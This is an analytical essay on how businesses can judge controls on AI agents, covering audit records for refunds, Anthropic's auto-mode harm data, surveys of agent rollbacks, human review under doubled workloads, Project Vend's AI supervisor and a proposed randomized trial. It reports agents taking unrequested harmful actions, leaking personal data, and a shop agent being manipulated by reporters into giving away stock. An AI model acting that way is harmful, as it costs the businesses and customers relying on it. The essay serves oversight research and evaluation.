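Louie says a company should be able to find out which language model was running when a mistake occurred, what data it generated, and whether a person or a machine made the error. That last question may have more than one answer. For the £180 coffee machine refund, the agent proposed a second remedy, a reviewer approved it, and a manager had decided what the reviewer would see. A useful record covers all of them:

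```
Action: refund £180 on order 88213
Proposed by: support agent, release 14, model version recorded
Permission: refund rule 6, approved by head of customer service
Reviewer: employee 27, authorised to approve up to £200
Shown to reviewer: saved copy of the request, screen version 3
Evidence opened: delivery record only
Opened 14:02:10, approved 14:02:19
Workload: 61st request of the shift, 18 waiting
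Result: paid 14:02:20
```

The reviewer took nine seconds and didn't open the warehouse record, which showed that a replacement had already gone out. But it was her 61st request of the shift, with 18 more waiting. If the saved screen didn't mention the replacement, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the screen and set the workload.

The record should also show that each person had the authority to give the permission. IMDA advises that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and that companies should record every delegation of authority. An employee who may refund up to £200 therefore can't approve a £400 refund or raise the agent's limit to that amount. Each employee needs a separate login, because with a shared one the record would show only that somebody in customer service had clicked "approve".

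## Judging the results businesses report

A retailer can use good records to see what its own agent did. To choose controls, it also wants to know what worked at other companies, and most of those results come from businesses that sell the controls or have recently bought them. How much the retailer can conclude from a result depends on how it was produced.

| Kind of evidence | What it might look like at a retailer | What it can show |
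|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison | A random half of conversations gets an extra check | Whether the check changed the outcome |
| Operating data | A month's log of blocks and refunds | How often something happened |
| Case report | One team describes its launch | That a result or a failure is possible |
| Survey | 500 managers answer questions about failures | What people in that position report |
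| Vendor claim | A supplier calls its product safe and gives no method | What to test before buying |

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers ranks near the top of this table, though the testers had none of their own work at risk. Uber reports error rates for its topic filter from operating data but gives no sample size.

IT Brew's *Agentic AI* provides the weakest evidence. It relies on the opinions of people at security, AI and law firms about whether guardrails work. Arnav Garg of the cybersecurity company Rubrik argues that even the best conversation filters wouldn't have prevented several recent failures, because the faults were in tools, configuration and network connections. Tests of fixed rules suggest the same, so he may well be right, but the article gives no failure rate for any control.

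### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic reports serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode. All the sessions were real work from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model rated how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but the data can't show that auto mode cut serious harm by about 60%.

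The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

With these invented flag rates, auto mode would have the lower percentage but slightly more harmful sessions. That could happen if, for example, an attempted action raised a flag even when auto mode blocked it. If the flag rates were equal, auto mode would have had far fewer harmful sessions.

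Grading by a model adds another problem, because the grader could make the same mistake as auto mode's classifier, which often fails by treating a vague request as consent. The grader would then record the resulting harm as something the user had asked for and leave it out of the count. Anthropic doesn't name the grading model or say whether people checked its grades.

Users also chose their own mode. Someone who works on a live database may prefer to approve each command, and that person's mistakes will be more severe in either mode. Other differences could make auto mode look worse, because an agent that stops less often may do more in each session. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

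Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so some sessions labelled "manual approval" may have run many commands that nobody read. The comparison is with manual approval as people use it in practice, and careful approval might do better.

The data give companies a reason not to assume that manual approval is safer. But the data cover only programming. Anthropic noted this limit on 22 October 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on three plans.

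### Blocks and output

At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included at least one block by auto mode. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure shows that the classifier blocked actions, but not that those blocks prevented any harm.

False alarms alone could produce the same figure. In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. At that rate, a session with 25 harmless calls has a 9.5% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁵). To find out whether the blocks prevented harm, Gusto could ask engineers to examine 100 of them and record what each action would have done.

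A correct block may not have prevented any harm, because another control might have caught the action. Gusto sends its agents' calls to outside tools through a proxy with its own restrictions. Engineers at Nuro use fixed rules to refuse the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. The results at both companies come from a combination of layers.

The customer reports are more useful as evidence of how much work the older controls took. Before auto mode, a Nuro engineer built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack, a workplace chat service. He dropped it when auto mode became available. Garner Health had maintained lists of approved commands by hand, which its platform engineering manager called tedious. Neither company reports that, before replacing its old control, it measured how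 much harm that control prevented.

Anthropic also says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but it doesn't say how many they shipped before. That matters because people who adopt a new tool early may already be unusually productive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where early adopters of AI tools had already been producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues. Simply comparing users with non-users would have made that lead look like an effect of the tools.

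### Review after output doubles

He and colleagues instead measured how each developer's output changed after adoption, and compared this with the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year.

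By April 2026, output per active developer had risen to 2.09 times its early-2025 level. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI use, but one of their stricter methods puts the average effect at about 14%. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but the effect on reviewers is much clearer. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

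| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers did more detailed reviews in total, but these covered a much smaller share of pull requests. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

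The company saw no obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review may have been a good substitute for some human review. But these measures don't capture security holes or code that is hard to maintain, and He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

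The extra output was also expensive. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging into the shared code, after the researchers allowed for their size. The setting was favourable, with no limit on AI budgets and plenty of new code. In the company's older code, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

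A company that tracked only finished pull requests would have recorded a success and missed the change in review. If the retailer's agent doubles the number of cases it handles, the retailer should also track how many requests staff examine properly. One sign of a proper examination is that the reviewer opened the evidence before approving the request.

### Rollbacks and mature guardrails

For *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure to businesses, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers about AI agents that communicate with customers. The respondents were directors or more senior, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, according to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026). Of the organisations that had deployed such an agent, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back. Among those that called their guardrails fully mature, the figure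 was 81%.

Only 62% of the organisations surveyed had an agent in service, and 74% of those had rolled back or shut down an agent because of a governance failure. That is about 46% of everyone surveyed, but ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports the 74% as three-quarters of companies. According to Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), the question was whether this had "ever" happened, so a company that switched off one of its ten agents for an hour would count the same as one that abandoned its only agent. The most common reason was exposure of personal data, cited by about four in ten of the companies that had rolled back an agent.

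Sinch explains the 81% by arguing that companies with mature guardrails monitor their agents better and so find more failures. This has some support, since 77% of technical leaders reported a rollback but only 69% of business leaders did. If Sinch is right, some rollbacks are successes, because a company that shuts down a leaking agent within an hour is better off than one that never notices. But the survey counts only the failures respondents knew about, so it can't show how many failures went unnoticed.

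Heavier use could explain the gap just as well. The average company used agents on 3.3 channels, such as web chat, email and WhatsApp. If each channel had an independent 36% chance of a rollback, the chance of at least one rollback would be 74% for a company with three channels and 83% for a company with four. Sinch describes the link between guardrail maturity and agent use only for financial services, where companies with more mature guardrails were further along in using agents.

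Sinch asked about rollbacks at any time in the past but about guardrails in the present, so its results don't show which came first. Some companies may have built mature guardrails because an agent had leaked customer data.

Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, argues that if governance were the fix, the most mature teams would roll back agents less often. The controls may not work, but the survey provides little evidence of that. The "fully mature" teams described themselves that way, and respondents judged themselves generously. Although 90% said they were confident in their readiness, 75% of the confident companies with agents in service had rolled one back. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the number of harmful incidents per 1,000 conversations before and after each company added its controls.

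Sinch concludes that companies need better communications infrastructure, which it sells. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between companies' satisfaction with their infrastructure and their confidence in using AI, the strongest correlation among 4,656 pairs of answers. But Sinch also reports that confident companies had no fewer failures. The correlation is therefore no reason for the retailer to expect that changing supplier would prevent a data leak.

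The survey is more useful as a warning about the staff time agents can require and the damage their failures can do. Sinch reports that 84% of engineering teams working on these agents spend at least half their time on safety controls, though respondents' estimates may not match timesheets. Asked about the main consequence of an agent failing, 35% of organisations named extra work for human staff and 34% named damage to their reputation. If the retailer had to switch off its agent and employees spent six minutes on each of its 2,000 daily conversations, it would need 200 extra staff hours a day.

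### Limits and disclosure

Engineers who build agents often report limiting what the agents can do alone and having people check their work. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey answers about 86 systems in use or on trial. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. About 23 of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods had people check the agents' work. One team let its agent write reports on software faults but not change the live system.

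These results can't show that the limits made the agents succeed. Pan and colleagues set out to study successful systems and found many participants through professional networks. Agents that companies abandoned may have had the same limits. The data are also from April to November 2025, and companies may have loosened the limits since.

Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and another 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. Most (80%) built agents to raise productivity, and few (12%) built them to reduce risk. Completion time is easy to measure, but a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may go unnoticed until a claim fails weeks later. Some teams spent months collecting and labelling test cases, and some kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents.

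A retailer that buys an agent may learn even less about its controls. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information on 30 widely used agents. They found no documented guardrails for nine, no internal safety results for 25, and documented testing by an outside organisation for only three.

The researchers didn't test the products, so companies may have controls they haven't described, though buyers can't judge those controls without a description. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

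Products for building business agents often leave the controls to the customer. Seven of the 13 that Staufer and colleagues examined had guardrails for customers to set up but no documented sandbox. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default, though agents that start automatically can run without it. HubSpot also had an outside firm test its security but published neither the method nor the results. The retailer should ask for both before it signs a contract.

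### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a case in which one AI agent supervised another. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had set up a small office shop run by an agent called Claudius, which lost money by giving staff discounts and free goods. In the second phase, they added another agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Cash set targets and ruled on Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers.

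Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds give up more than discounts because they return the full price. Cash also approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them. If Anthropic had reported only the drop in discounts and giveaways, the supervisor would have looked like a success.

The same shift could cost the retailer money. Suppose that each week its agent gives 100 discounts of £10 and 20 refunds of £34, at a cost of £1,680. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the cost rises to £2,240. The retailer should therefore judge a control by the combined cost of discounts and refunds.

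The shop did begin to make money, but Anthropic suspects this may have been in spite of Cash. Anthropic had also given Claudius newer models, better instructions, customer records and constant access to what each item had cost, and employees had grown tired of pressing for deals. One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was simply requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

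Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop. According to an account carried by To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5, and the reporters staged a "boardroom coup" against Cash. The reporters tested the setups from both phases, so not every loss is evidence against the supervised version. These accounts cover one very small shop, but they are credible evidence of failure because Anthropic had little to gain from publishing the ones it did.

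### The missing comparison

Project Vend changed too many things at once to show what the supervisor contributed, and Anthropic's flagged sessions came from users who had chosen their own controls. The most useful comparison for the retailer would keep the task the same, add layers one at a time, and measure harm, cost and what happens to customers, but nobody appears to have published one.

The retailer could run one by randomly assigning customers to four groups:

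| Group | Fixed rules | Supervising model | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing A with B would show what the model adds to the rules, and comparing B with D would show what people add once the model is in place. Group C is necessary because reviewers may add a lot to fixed rules but little to a model that already catches the same mistakes. Every group keeps the fixed rules, and groups A and B need a refund cap low enough for the retailer to afford the losses. The retailer should assign customers to groups, rather than individual conversations, so that someone refused in one group can't try again in another. It should also keep the agent's model and the returns policy unchanged throughout.

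Staff would then audit a random sample of conversations from each group, without knowing which group a conversation came from. They would record wrong payments, disclosures of private data and false promises, whether or not any check had flagged them. The retailer would also record valid refunds refused, repeat contacts, time to resolution, staff hours and computing costs.

The number of conversations needed depends on how common the harm is. If 3% of conversations in one group and 2% in another contain a failure, the retailer needs to audit about 3,800 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes each, auditing all four groups would take nearly 1,300 hours, which is expensive, but a large company could afford it.

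Serious harm is much harder to measure. If one conversation in 10,000 discloses private data, detecting a 50% drop would take about 470,000 conversations in each group. At 2,000 conversations a day, the retailer would need more than two and a half years to fill all four groups. It would have to pool its results with other companies, or send the same planted attacks through each group using invented customer accounts.
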